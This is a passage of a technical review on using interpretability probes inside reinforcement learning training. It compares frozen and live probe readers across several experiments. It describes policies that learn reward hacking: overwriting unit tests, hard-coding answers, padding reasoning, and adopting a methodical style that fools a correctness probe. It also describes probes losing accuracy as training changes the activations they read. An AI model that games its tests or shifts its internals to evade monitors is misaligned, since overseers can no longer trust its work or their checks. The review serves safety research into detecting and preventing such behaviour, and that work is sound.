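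*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, the literature review that summarizes *The Obfuscation Atlas*, gives examples of such text. Policies that hard-coded answers to programming tests presented this as responsible engineering, admitted it outside the graded part of the answer, or filled the context with noise. These texts score well even when the original model reads them, so using a frozen copy does not help against them. Prasad and colleagues therefore multiply the probe's score by ratings of the text's legibility and relevance. A policy can also score well by narrowing what it writes about. In one setting of Wolf and colleagues, about 74% of the problems were about sorting and ordering after training, compared with 32% before.

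Freezing may even make this weakness worse, because a fixed reader's errors stay the same for the whole run. In *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for the confidence of its predictions on mathematics problems. When a fixed copy measured the confidence, the policy learned after about 100 steps to append an easy problem that it had already solved, and its accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the evolving policy measured its own confidence. This reward came from output probabilities, so the result may not carry over to a probe.

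The second drawback is that the frozen copy has to process unfamiliar text. A developer fits the probe to the copy's activations on text from the original model, but training then moves the policy towards text that the original model rarely wrote. Wolf and colleagues warn that their reward can degrade as training continues. A probe on the live policy's activations is also applied to this unfamiliar text, but the policy has at least been trained on it.

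Freezing the copy also prevents it from learning what the policy learns. Suppose a coding agent discovers during training that a sequence of ordinary-looking commands disables the tests. The policy may come to represent that sequence as cheating, and a probe on its current activations could then flag it. The frozen copy never learned what the commands do, so its activations may resemble those on honest work. The copy also keeps the original model's mistakes. If the original model has the wrong birth year for somebody and the policy learns the right one, a probe on the copy may penalize the correction as a falsehood.

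*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar limit for frozen reward models in simulated environments. Training on the frozen model was enough when it already captured the true reward, but otherwise the agent exploited the model and performance collapsed. Letting the reward model keep learning from the observed rewards would not have solved this, because it would have learned to assign high reward to the exploit.

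Using a frozen copy also sacrifices part of the original reason for examining the policy's activations. Suppose one agent leaves a confidential file unopened only because its activations represent a test, and another would have left the file alone anyway. Both produce the same log, which is all the copy receives, so the copy can't distinguish them. Its activations show what the original model would represent on reading the text. That matches what the policy represents at the start of training, but the two diverge further with every update. Any information missing from the text is lost. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured large drops in accuracy after removing telltale words, which suggests that the loss can be large.

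Finally, a separate frozen copy requires more memory and compute. At two bytes per weight, a copy of a 12-billion-weight model, the size that Prasad and colleagues trained, takes up 24 gigabytes. Developers who use a KL penalty already run such a copy as the reference model, and the probe can use its activations. LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, also avoids a second full set of weights, because switching the matrices off restores the original model. It still requires an extra pass over each rollout. If the probe later serves as a monitor and works only on the original model, the developer must host both networks after training, which Prasad and colleagues note would double the number of parameters.

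### A trustworthy reward and readable activations

Two different goals are easy to confuse here. One is a trustworthy reward, in which the score of a given text keeps its meaning while the policy trains on it. The other is readable activations, so that a probe on the policy's own network still detects the concept after training. Ten updates of the two-token policy, with $v$ held at 1, show how far apart they can be:

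| | Share of rollouts with token 1 | Policy's own activation on token 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73% | 1 |
| After training with a live reader | 52% | 0.07 |
| After training with a frozen reader | 22% | −1.25 |

With the live reader, the penalty fades as the activation fades, and training stalls at about one half. The frozen reader penalizes token 1 just as heavily at the end as at the start, so the behaviour improves far more. But $u$ also keeps falling, so the original probe works less well as a monitor than it does after training with the live reader. It would give the penalized token a score of −1.25, below the harmless token's 0.

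A network with billions of weights has many other ways to make a token rarer, so the damage should usually be much smaller, and the effect can have the opposite sign. In the toy policy with $v = -1$, training with a frozen reader raises the activation on token 1, which makes it easier to detect. The frozen reader's reward gives the policy no incentive to hide its activations or to keep them readable.

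Ordinary rewards cause drift as well. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that probes for deception lost accuracy during training on a task reward alone. A separate frozen copy can't prevent drift that the task reward causes.

Goodfire treats the two goals as one when it cites the probes' continued accuracy on the trained policy as evidence that the method works as intended. That accuracy is a valuable finding about one training run, but using a frozen copy does not guarantee it. In the interview, McGrath is more cautious about the second goal. He would not yet use the technique to train a frontier model, because companies such as Anthropic plan to use interpretability to test the finished model. He would first want auditing exercises to show that such tests still work. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, also advises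 against using the technique to make a model less deceptive, at least for now.

McGrath mentions a safeguard that directly aims to keep the policy's representations readable by the probe, though Goodfire did not need it in its own run. The developer would run the policy on a fixed set of reference texts during training and penalize any change in the probe's output. In the two-token example, this would hold $u$ near 1 and push the learning into other weights. But the penalty needs gradients through the probe, and it constrains only the probe's score, so a network could keep the right score on the reference texts while its representation of falsehood on other texts moved to where the probe doesn't detect it.

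### Separating what a model knows from what it chooses

A different design would split the network being trained instead of adding a second one. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, takes this idea from the human brain. He accepts the usual warning against training language models on interpretability tools, but he thinks the brain also bases rewards on what it reads from its own learned concepts, and still works. His example is compassion, which people can feel just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, without seeing the friend.

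In Byrnes's explanation, beliefs and desires sit in different parts of the brain. Prediction errors update the beliefs, and reward updates the desires, which he models as a linear function that scores how good a thought or plan from the belief side is. The probe reads the beliefs, and its output changes the reward. Because the reward updates only the desires, no gradient from it directly changes the representations that the probe depends on.

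If we treat $u$ as the belief and $v$ as the desire in the two-token policy, and let the reward train only $v$, the reward can no longer change $u$, as it can with a frozen reader. After ten updates, $v$ has fallen to −1.25 and the policy writes token 1 in 22% of its rollouts, exactly as with the frozen reader. But $u$ is still 1, so the probe still detects the token at full strength. The live and frozen readers also give identical scores throughout, so the second copy is unnecessary.

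Reward can still influence which plan the system chooses, as Byrnes acknowledged in a correction dated 13 February 2026. Suppose the belief side already contains two plans for deceiving, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. Prediction errors won't create or favour the second plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward makes it more likely, and rewards for partial steps can gradually lead the system to it. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the same training applied to a language model, because the reward can't directly build an evasive plan that the belief side lacks.

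One commenter suggested a simpler explanation for the brain's success: people need an accurate model of others' feelings for many purposes, so the signal is hard to corrupt. Byrnes answered that usefulness keeps the model accurate but does not keep it connected to the reward. He believes that some autistic adults find innate social reactions so overwhelming that they learn to avoid triggering them, for instance by avoiding eye contact. In his view, they still understand that another person is angry. In his terms, their beliefs are intact but the link to their desires has weakened. He doesn't claim that the mechanism is robust even in people. Another commenter doubted that the brain has such a system for anything as complex as caring about other minds, though it seemed plausible for spatial tasks such as moving an object.

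For language models, the harder problem is that nobody has identified separate parameters for beliefs and desires. Byrnes calls this a huge difference between language models and brains. A commenter proposed gradient routing, a technique that restricts which weights a given training signal may change, so that rewards from a probe would update only the parameters for desires. The commenter also asked whether such parameters exist and whether a developer would have to build the division in from the start of training. Two further questions were whether the resulting model could compete with ordinary ones and whether training would still produce a more roundabout way to defeat the probe.

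Another comment described a method that avoids the search for such parameters by not changing any weights. An automated process rewrites the model's prompt to earn more reward, and a person reads the finished prompt to see what the model would learn from it. Because the weights stay fixed, the network processes any given sequence of tokens exactly as before, but a new prompt can still change the activations on the tokens that follow it.

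A cruder split is possible in any language model. If the probe reads layer 22 of 36, the developer can freeze the first 22 layers and train only the rest on the reward. The probed activations on a given text then cannot change. Like a frozen reader, those layers can't learn new concepts, and the policy loses much of its capacity to learn. The trained layers could also stop using the representation that the probe reads and compute their own. The probe would then keep giving the same scores, but they would be less useful for predicting what the policy will do.

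## Experiments that put a probe's score into training

The toy policies show that a probe's score can mislead training even when no gradient passes through the probe, but they don't show how quickly this happens in a language model. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) ran an unusually clean test, rewarding a small model only for a probe's score on a task where a program could check every answer.

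### A probe's score as the whole reward

The task was Countdown, an arithmetic game that Qiu and colleagues also used. In this version, the model must use each of three or four given numbers exactly once. The checker gives a score of 1 for a correct expression, 0.1 for a well-formed but wrong one, and 0 for anything else. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. Training it on the checker's score for 100 steps with RLOO raised its single-attempt success rate from 28.6% to 53.5%.

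Yeung and Ramaswamy then fitted a linear probe to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The probe's input was the activation at the end of the model's written reasoning, just before the answer. On 406 held-out problems its AUROC was 0.98, so it ranked a correct rollout above a wrong one 98% of the time. This result may not hold for kinds of rollout that the test did not include.

The probe was very useful as long as nothing was trained on its score. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Answering only the highest-scoring half of cases gave 98% accuracy. A probe fitted at the same position before training on the checker reached an AUROC of only about 0.90, so that training had also made correctness easier to read.

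In the next experiment, the only reward for 100 steps was the probe's estimated probability that the answer was correct. The program reloaded a refreshed probe every round. It recorded the checker's verdict but did not train on it. Run A started from the model already trained on the checker, and run B started from the model before that training.

| Step | Run A: probe | Run A: checker | Run B: probe | Run B: checker |
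|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

In run A, the probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while the checker's fell from 0.57 to 0.32. Both scores rose for the first 20 steps, so nothing looked wrong during that time. In run B, the scores diverged almost immediately, perhaps because Yeung and Ramaswamy had fitted the probe to rollouts from the other starting model.

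Accuracy fell more than the checker's averages suggest, because a well-formed wrong answer still earns 0.1. If every answer in run A was well-formed, a final average of 0.321 means only about 25% were correct. A separate evaluation of each rollout's first answer found that 23.6% were correct, compared with 55.0% for the model that run A started from. Run B's accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

### What the policy learned to write

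The policy in run B learned to sound methodical. Yeung and Ramaswamy looked for seven stylistic markers in the written reasoning, including "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the answer. The model trained on the checker used an average of 2.0 of these markers, and run B's final policy used 4.3. Among wrong answers, the share with at least three markers rose from 12.5% to 100%.

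In one rollout the policy had to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68. It answered $(62 - 58) \times (89 - 68)$, which uses every number once but equals 84.

The probe probably rewarded this style because markers and correct answers tended to occur together in the rollouts used to fit it (correlation +0.32). Yeung and Ramaswamy point out that these rollouts did not contrast wrong answers in a methodical style with correct answers in a plain one. A linear classifier could therefore score well by relying partly on style, and its AUROC would not reveal this. They suggest fitting probes to solutions rewritten in one neutral style, but did not test this.

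The two runs converged on different text, though both reached a probe score of about 0.99. Run B's policy gave one answer and stopped, while run A's wrote many answers in a row. The marker counts come only from run B, so the explanation is less certain for run A.

These results also don't show how much of the rise in score came from changes in the text. The writing clearly changed, but the network reading it also changed at every reload, and Yeung and Ramaswamy do not report how the starting network would have scored the final rollouts. If the style alone produced the high scores, a frozen reader would have scored the text just as highly.

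### "Gradient access" without a gradient

Yeung and Ramaswamy explain their results by how much "gradient access" the policy has to the probe. They describe the probe-only reward as full access, in which the probe "IS the loss". Their code does not match this description, because it used the probe's score only as a number in RLOO's advantages.

Without this correction, a reader might take the phrase literally and try to prevent the collapse by adding a stop-gradient, which would have left every update the same. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that a fully detached probe can ruin a policy's performance within 100 steps. The designs differ in how strongly the probe's score influences which rollouts training reinforces.

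### Did the rewarded direction start to affect the answers?

A probe can read a direction in the activations that the network does not use. To test whether this probe's direction influenced the model, Yeung and Ramaswamy paused the model at the end of its reasoning, added a vector along that direction to the activation at layer 16, and let the model finish. For comparison, they added a random vector of the same length. The strength is the length of the added vector relative to that of a typical activation.

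| Strength | Difference in accuracy from the random vector, before probe training | After run A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.072 | +0.041 |
| 1 | +0.021 | +0.083 |
| 2 | −0.031 | −0.052 |

They conclude that the direction had no measurable influence before the probe-based training and gained some during it. As a control, they repeated the test on run A's final policy with the direction of another correctness probe, which was nearly perpendicular to the first and was not used in the reward. At strength 1, the difference was −0.015.

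If this is real, it would be an important side effect, because training would have changed what the probed direction does inside the network as well as what the policy writes. But the evidence is very weak. The test used about 100 unfinished rollouts, so +0.083 is about eight answers. If the two conditions are treated as independent samples, the standard error is about 0.06 and the 95% interval is roughly −0.03 to +0.20. The effect also changed sign at strength 2, and Yeung and Ramaswamy had counted a difference of −0.072 before training as no effect.

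The random vectors used for comparison are a further problem. Adding the probe's direction raised accuracy only from 23.7% to 25.3%, while adding a random vector lowered it to 17.0%, which accounts for most of the gap between the two. In the control test, on the same policy and at the same strength, the random vector gave 25.8%. The two tests had slightly different starting accuracies, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of random vector seems to matter about as much as the claimed effect. Establishing that effect would require many random vectors and several hundred more rollouts.

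### Using the score to discount a task reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried designs that keep the checker in the reward. In one, the reward is the checker's score multiplied by the probe's. A wrong answer then gets at most 0.1, however high its probe score, while a correct one can get up to 1. The main result is that accuracy did not collapse. After 100 steps from the same starting point as run B, the policy's first answers were correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for training on the checker alone. The gain was not statistically significant when they counted one rollout per problem ($p \approx 0.18$).

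That protection requires a checker that the policy cannot fool. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) used a discount in a setting where the policy could fool the checker. The models earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, as in the coding task of Wong and colleagues, and could also overwrite the tests. At first they wrote replacement tests that their own programs failed, and after about ten steps they mostly returned to honest attempts. Those rarely succeeded, and from about step 25 the models cheated with tests that could not fail. Limiting how many correct rollouts counted in each update made the successful cheating start sooner.

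To discourage this, Wu and Tang built a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one of each pair describing an illegitimate shortcut. They projected the policy's own activations on this direction, which makes it a live reader. (They describe the activation as coming from the prompt's last token. Every rollout for a prompt would then get the same score and no discount, so the method presumably read the rollout itself.) Let $z$ be a rollout's score in standard deviations above its group's average. Rollouts with $z > 0$ have their reward $R$ changed to

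$$R' = R\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. An alternative version subtracts $\alpha z$ instead. For a successful cheat that scores one standard deviation above average, the formulas give the rewards below. The cheating rates are for Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion weights.

| Version | Reward for the cheat | Cheating after training |
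|---|---|---|
| No discount | 3.5 | 99.9% |
| Multiplied, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.94 | 84.0% |
| Subtracted, $\alpha = 2$ | 1.5 | 64.8% |
| Multiplied, $\alpha = 2$ | −1.62 | 24.9% |

The last row is the only one in which this cheat earns less than the 0.5 points for an honest program that compiles but fails. This probably explains why cheating drops sharply between $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$. Since $\sigma(z)$ exceeds one half whenever $z$ is positive, setting $\alpha = 2$ turns the reward negative for every rollout with an above-average shortcut score, even if its program is correct. That is roughly half of each group.

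The results held across models. Cheating fell from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and from about 75–79% to 16–18% for two Qwen3 models. Phi-4-mini's success on honest tests recovered from 1.2% to 12.0%, not far below the 15.2% it reached when training offered no way to cheat.

Wu and Tang did not show that their direction survived this training. They extracted it again from models trained with and without the opportunity to cheat, and it was almost unchanged (cosine similarity of at least 0.99), but neither model had been trained against the shortcut score. The test also used the everyday sentence pairs, so the direction could stay the same on those pairs even if the activations on cheating programs shifted. The remaining 15% to 25% of cheating might be programs with low shortcut scores, or cheats that training had not yet removed.

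### Using the score to select rollouts

Probe scores can also determine which rollouts a policy trains on without being part of the reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy sampled eight rollouts per problem, kept the four with the highest probe scores, and gave the other four an advantage of zero, while the checker still supplied the reward. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, again not significantly above 58.3%.

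The average number of answers per rollout fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which the paper interprets as a policy that "commits early, gets it right". An average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of rollouts contained no answer. In a related set of runs, the training program also stopped every rollout at its first answer. If it did so here too, the selection could not have acted directly on later answers, and the drop was a side effect.

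*Drop the Act* uses a probe on a frozen model to filter out reasoning written for show. To label examples for the probe, Parekh and Goyal interrupted rollouts after each step and told the model to answer immediately. They counted every step after the first correct forced answer as padding, then fitted the probe to the original model's activations on the labeled steps. During GRPO, a separate frozen copy of the original model processed each rollout, and the probe scored the copy's activations. Rollouts whose average score reached a threshold received zero reward and zero advantage.

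Filtering a rollout differs slightly from dropping it, because its zero reward still counts towards the group's average. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and the filter sets the reward of two correct ones to zero. The average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so each remaining correct rollout is 0.75 above average instead of 0.5, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The filtered rollouts contribute no gradient.

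On programming problems, the share of rollouts the probe flagged for padding fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A penalty on length alone made the rollouts shorter but raised the share to 37.4%. A GPT-4.1 judge that did not see the probe's scores rated 73% of rollouts free of padding after training with the filter, compared with 49% without it. (The conference abstract reports the same 24-point gain but names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge.) The reductions of 100% on school mathematics and 50% on general knowledge are less impressive because they reflect drops from three flagged rollouts to zero and from eight to four, out of 500.

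The filter may also have reduced accuracy somewhat. Without random sampling, the final checkpoint solved 18.3% of the programming problems with the filter and 21.4% without it. The difference is four problems out of 131, with one training run per condition, so it could easily be due to chance. *Drop the Act* instead emphasizes the best score during training, which was higher with the filter (37% versus 30%).

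After training, the original probe still separated padded from unpadded programming rollouts perfectly, but it was applied to the frozen copy's activations, not the policy's. The result is therefore evidence only against text-driven evasion. A new probe that Parekh and Goyal fitted to the trained policy provides more relevant evidence. It flagged 6.9% of the filtered policy's rollouts and 29.0% of the unfiltered policy's, close to the original probe's figures. The concept therefore remained readable in the policy, though its direction may have changed.

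Selection can also fail. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), an earlier benchmark on the same kind of programming task, compared dropping flagged rollouts with penalizing them. It used a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.99, but the policy still learned to cheat in one of three runs that dropped flagged rollouts. During that run, the probe became less accurate until it flagged more than half of all rollouts, including honest ones. The few cheating rollouts it missed then made up much of the remaining data and dominated the updates.

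In the benchmark, the trained model still cheated on 0.9% of test problems even when the correct labels were used to drop every true cheat from training. Some of the remaining rollouts overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, so they did not count as cheats, and training on them preserved the habit of overwriting. A penalty based on the correct labels kept cheating at about zero.

### The score as a penalty or as a baseline

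The probe also did better as a penalty in the benchmark. None of the three penalized runs learned to cheat, although the probe classified only 80% of rollouts correctly during training. With a simulated detector that was 90% accurate, one of three runs learned to cheat, partly because the penalty was too small. Cheating still earned an average reward of 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. *Steering RL Training* calculates that a penalty of 4 would have reduced the average to −0.1.

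The probe succeeded early enough that its resistance to cheating hardly mattered. No penalized run produced more than three cheats in its roughly 51,000 rollouts, so the policy had almost no opportunity to learn which cheats the probe missed. Nearly all of the probe's errors were therefore false alarms on honest work, and with such errors, training can reward lower probe scores even when there is no cheating. The benchmark did not test whether scores on identical text had drifted. It fitted the probe to the original model's activations and didn't differentiate through it, but doesn't specify whether the probe scored activations from the original model or the changing policy during training.

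Three runs were also too few to establish that penalties work. The larger follow-up by Wong and colleagues used ten runs per condition, twice as many steps and a probe on the policy's own activations. In most penalized runs, the policy learned to cheat. But the team had trained that probe to detect deception using other kinds of text, and its AUROC on the programming task was 0.84. When they fitted a probe to cheating programs from three earlier runs, its AUROC was 0.98 and the penalty suppressed cheating again.

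Yeung and Ramaswamy propose using a probe as a baseline instead, which would remove the incentive to raise or lower its score. The advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ would be

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} v(y_j)$$

where $r_i$ is the checker's reward and $v(y_j)$ is the probe's score on each of the other rollouts. Like other baselines that do not depend on rollout $i$, it would leave the average gradient unchanged, whatever the probe's errors. A badly wrong probe could, however, make the updates noisier. They wrote the code but did not run the comparison. Even if it works as intended, the checker's reward would still change the shared weights, so the probe might need refitting.

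### What separates success from failure

| Experiment | Network the probe read | Role of the score | Behaviour | Condition of the probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeung and Ramaswamy, probe only | Copy reloaded from recent checkpoints | Whole reward | Accuracy collapsed | Gave wrong answers about 0.99 |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy, with the checker | Not specified | Multiplier or selector | Accuracy held | Not reported |
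| Wu and Tang | The policy | Discount | Cheating fell by about three quarters or more | Not tested on the penalized models |
| *Steering RL Training* | Not specified | Penalty or selector | 0 of 3 and 1 of 3 runs cheated | No test on identical text |
| Wong and colleagues, probe fitted to the task | The policy | Penalty | Cheating suppressed | Scores on identical text fell in new runs |
| *Drop the Act* | Frozen copy of the original model | Selector | Less padding | Worked on the frozen copy; a new probe worked on the policy |

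No experiment in the table sent a gradient through the probe, so the presence or absence of a stop-gradient cannot explain why some failed. The choice of network does not cleanly separate the successes from the failures either, since both live and frozen readers appear among the successes. But the experiments also differ in model, task and reward, and none compares two readers with everything else held fixed, so they cannot show that the choice of reader is unimportant.

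The experiments differ most clearly in whether anything besides the probe could distinguish good work from bad. In the course project, training failed badly when the probe's score was the whole reward, but the same kind of probe did no harm once a reliable checker limited the reward for wrong answers. Where the policy could fool the checker, success depended on giving a typical cheat less reward than an honest attempt, as in the strongest version of Wu and Tang's discount.

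High accuracy before training did not ensure that a probe would stay reliable once its score was used in training. The Countdown probe and the first cheating probe had almost the same AUROC, 0.98 and 0.99. But the cheating probe had learned from programs written by models that had already discovered the cheat, so its examples included the behaviour that the reward would otherwise favour. The Countdown probe's examples included few wrong answers in the methodical style that training on its score later produced. A developer could collect such failures by letting a trial run go wrong, then refit the probe on those rollouts, though a new run may fail in a different way.

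Good behaviour is also poor evidence that the probe still works. When Wong and colleagues added the penalty and repeated the three runs that had supplied their cheating examples, the probe's scores on identical text did not change. In seven runs with new random seeds, the scores fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least as much as with the less accurate deception probe (0.24). The penalty still suppressed cheating in these runs, so a developer who looked only at the programs would not have noticed that the probe was working less well.

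## Experiments in which a frozen copy reads the text

Most of the experiments so far checked a policy's behaviour more carefully than its activations. Prasad and colleagues checked both when they trained a model to correct its own factual errors. They computed the reward with probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and after training they applied the same probes to the policy's own activations.

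### From a doubtful claim to a reward

The policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google. The prompts came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. A typical answer contained about 65 checkable claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, used web search to check almost 5 million claims from the original model's answers and found 23% unsupported.

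The team trained four probes on labels from Gemini. Each probe is a small network that learns which tokens to attend to, so it is more flexible than the linear probe in the Curie example. One probe marks where a claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. The other two grade what the policy does about a flagged claim, and only their scores enter the reward.

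Suppose the policy writes that Marie Curie was born in Paris. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The frozen copy reads the answer, and the detection probes flag the claim if they put the probability that it is false at 0.7 or more.
2. A new prompt shows the policy its claim and asks it to maintain, retract or correct it in a short passage that could continue the answer. The policy writes 32 such passages.
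3. The frozen copy, prompted as a judge, rates whether each passage is legible and specific, and whether it does what the policy said it would do.
4. The frozen copy reads the passage, and the probe for corrections or the probe for retractions scores it.
5. The algorithm compares each passage's reward with the average for the 32 and updates the policy.

Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as a product of legibility, relevance and the probe's score, but their detailed rules use the first two mostly as pass/fail checks. An illegible or overlong passage gets −0.2. A vague passage gets 0, as does any decision to maintain the claim. A correction that passes the checks gets the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. For a retraction, the program also multiplies the score by 0.65, because admitting doubt is easier than supplying the right fact. If the probe scores both at 0.8, "it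 was Warsaw, not Paris" gets 0.8 and "I'm not sure she was born in Paris" gets 0.52.

Even so, the policy first learned the easier option, which was to retract false claims rather than correct them. After 60 updates, it successfully retracted about half of the false claims flagged by the probes, but corrected only 3% of them. An adjustable penalty on retractions then pushed it towards a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

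Training ran for 360 updates on 32,768 passages each, almost 12 million passages in total. Computing the rewards for the first 300 updates cost about \$3,800, while Gemini's web searches alone would have cost about \$344,000. A KL penalty kept the policy close to a reference model, which the team replaced with the current policy every 192 updates.

### Where the 58% comes from

The main result is a 58% cut in hallucinations, meaning claims that Gemini found unsupported. This figure is for the trained policy together with its probes, which keep running after training. The probes flag claims as the policy writes. The policy then produces 32 passages about each flagged claim, and the program inserts the best one into the answer. The paper's counts for 999 test prompts show how each step adds to the total reduction.

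| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Part of the 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, writing without help | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, with passages inserted into its answer | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the claims that those passages resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points of the improvement reflect how the policy writes on its own. The number of claims per answer stayed at about 63, so this gain did not come from saying less. The reward scored only the short passages about flagged claims, so the improvement presumably spread to the ordinary answers through the shared weights.

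The 35 points arise because a correction early in an answer changes what follows. The policy avoids claims that would have built on the error, and it may also become more careful in general. Even without reinforcement learning, the same probes and inserted passages give a 24.9-point reduction from this effect, and about 31% overall. Training on the probes' scores therefore accounts for roughly 27 of the 58 points, including a small gain from choosing among 32 passages. Imitating the labelled passages brought the overall reduction to only 39% and did not make the ordinary answers more accurate.

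Retractions count as successes in the last 13 points, although the reader still doesn't learn the fact. Of the false claims that the probes caught, the final system corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly. It also withdrew or altered about one true claim per answer, which the 13 points already take into account. The original model maintained 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, but the trained policy maintained almost none, because doing so never earned a reward. In one answer about a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy said it knew of no such case and then kept retracting its sentences. About 3% of answers derailed in this way. The policy had not been trained to continue an answer after an inserted passage, and Prasad and colleagues expect that such training and a more capable original model would solve the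 problem.

### Testing the reward probes on the trained policy

Prasad and colleagues had the trained policy write 32 passages for each flagged claim and took the most common decision among them. Of the passages with that decision, they kept the one that a reward probe scored highest. They ran this selection twice, once with the probes on the policy's activations and once with the probes on the original model's. The table gives averages over three random seeds, measured without inserting the passages into the answers.

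| Who wrote the passages, and how one was chosen | False claims corrected | Retracted | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one passage | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| Original model, best of 32 | 11.4% | 19.3% | 30.7% |
| Trained policy, one passage | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% |
| Trained policy, best of 32, probes on the policy | 22.9% | 32.4% | 55.3% |
| Trained policy, best of 32, probes on the original model | 22.7% | 32.7% | 55.5% |

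If training had moved the policy's activations to where the probes no longer worked, the fourth row should be clearly worse than the fifth, but the two differ by only 0.2 points. This is evidence against severe damage to the probes, which few other projects have looked for.

But the test is not very sensitive. Choosing among 32 passages raised the original model's success rate by almost 14 points, and the trained policy's by only 3. The trained policy's passages may be more alike, or its remaining errors may be ones the probes cannot recognize. In either case, using a probe that had lost much of its accuracy would probably lower the success rate by only a few points. Choosing at random among the passages that made the winning decision would show how low the success rate can go, but the paper doesn't report that result.

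Selection also uses only the order of the scores. If a change in the policy's weights lowered every passage's score by 0.3, the same passage would still be selected, but a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score would raise far fewer alarms.

The detection probes do use a fixed threshold, and their detection rate barely changed after training. Reading each model's own activations, they caught about 62% of the original model's false claims and about 61% of the trained policy's. However, these probes only selected which claims the policy had to reconsider. Their scores never entered the reward, so training was less likely to affect them.

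### The missing live reader

In Goodfire's announcement, Prasad and colleagues conclude that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment could not compare the two, because with a frozen reader, changing the policy's representations alone would not have raised its reward, however easy that change might have been.

To show that freezing protected the probes, the team would have needed a second run, identical except that the reward probes read the policy's changing activations. The paper and its appendices report no such run. Their comparisons, such as the one with imitation, test whether the reward is useful.

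A live reader might have worked just as well. The learning rate was low, the KL penalty limited how fast the policy could drift, and the policy could earn the reward honestly. The outputs also changed little, with the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original model averaging less than 0.02 per token on factual claims in ordinary answers. Wong and colleagues saw probe scores fall on identical text with a live reader, but they trained a smaller model on programming problems that it could solve by cheating.

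Freezing alone is also not enough. In an earlier version of the project, the team replaced the probes with grades that Gemma gave in words, and the policy trained on these grades made more false claims than before. This judge's weights were apparently frozen too. Prasad and colleagues attribute the result to the judge's poor ability to tell good passages from bad ones. They found the experiment too expensive to repeat with the final method.

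The paper is more cautious than the announcement, though the announcement also describes the result as "only a first data point". Prasad and colleagues say that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the policy in this case than evading the probe. They consider it plausible that this would change with further optimization, and call for more work on whether freezing is an effective safeguard. The share of false claims that the policy corrected was still rising at the last update, so the policy could still earn more reward honestly. Pressure to exploit the probes' errors would probably be strongest once it no longer could.

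### A frozen scorer that the policy exploited

Zhao and colleagues did compare a frozen and a live scorer in otherwise matching runs, and the frozen one did worse. Their score was not a concept probe. It measured the model's confidence in its own output, which they call self-certainty:

$$C(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $U$ is a distribution that gives every possible token the same probability. With only two possible tokens, a 50/50 prediction has a certainty of 0, a 90/10 prediction has 0.51 and a 99/1 prediction has 1.61. An answer's score is the average certainty over its tokens.

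With live self-certainty as the only reward, GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for a reward based on the correct answers. The frozen scorer failed after about 100 updates, when the policy learned to pad its answers with an easy problem it had already solved.

The trick works because the score is an average. Suppose the frozen copy assigns a certainty of 15 to the working on a hard problem and 25 to an easy problem of the same length. Adding the easy problem raises the average to 20, although the answer to the original question is no better. The frozen copy gives this bonus at every update.

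Zhao and colleagues did not test why the live scorer resisted, but it may be because the scorer changes along with the policy. As the policy trains on its own solutions, its certainty on the hard ones also rises. If that certainty reaches 23, the same trick adds only 1 point, and other differences between the answers can outweigh it. (If the trick were the only difference, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore its full advantage.) The live scorer has also been trained on the kind of text the policy now writes, while the frozen copy has not.

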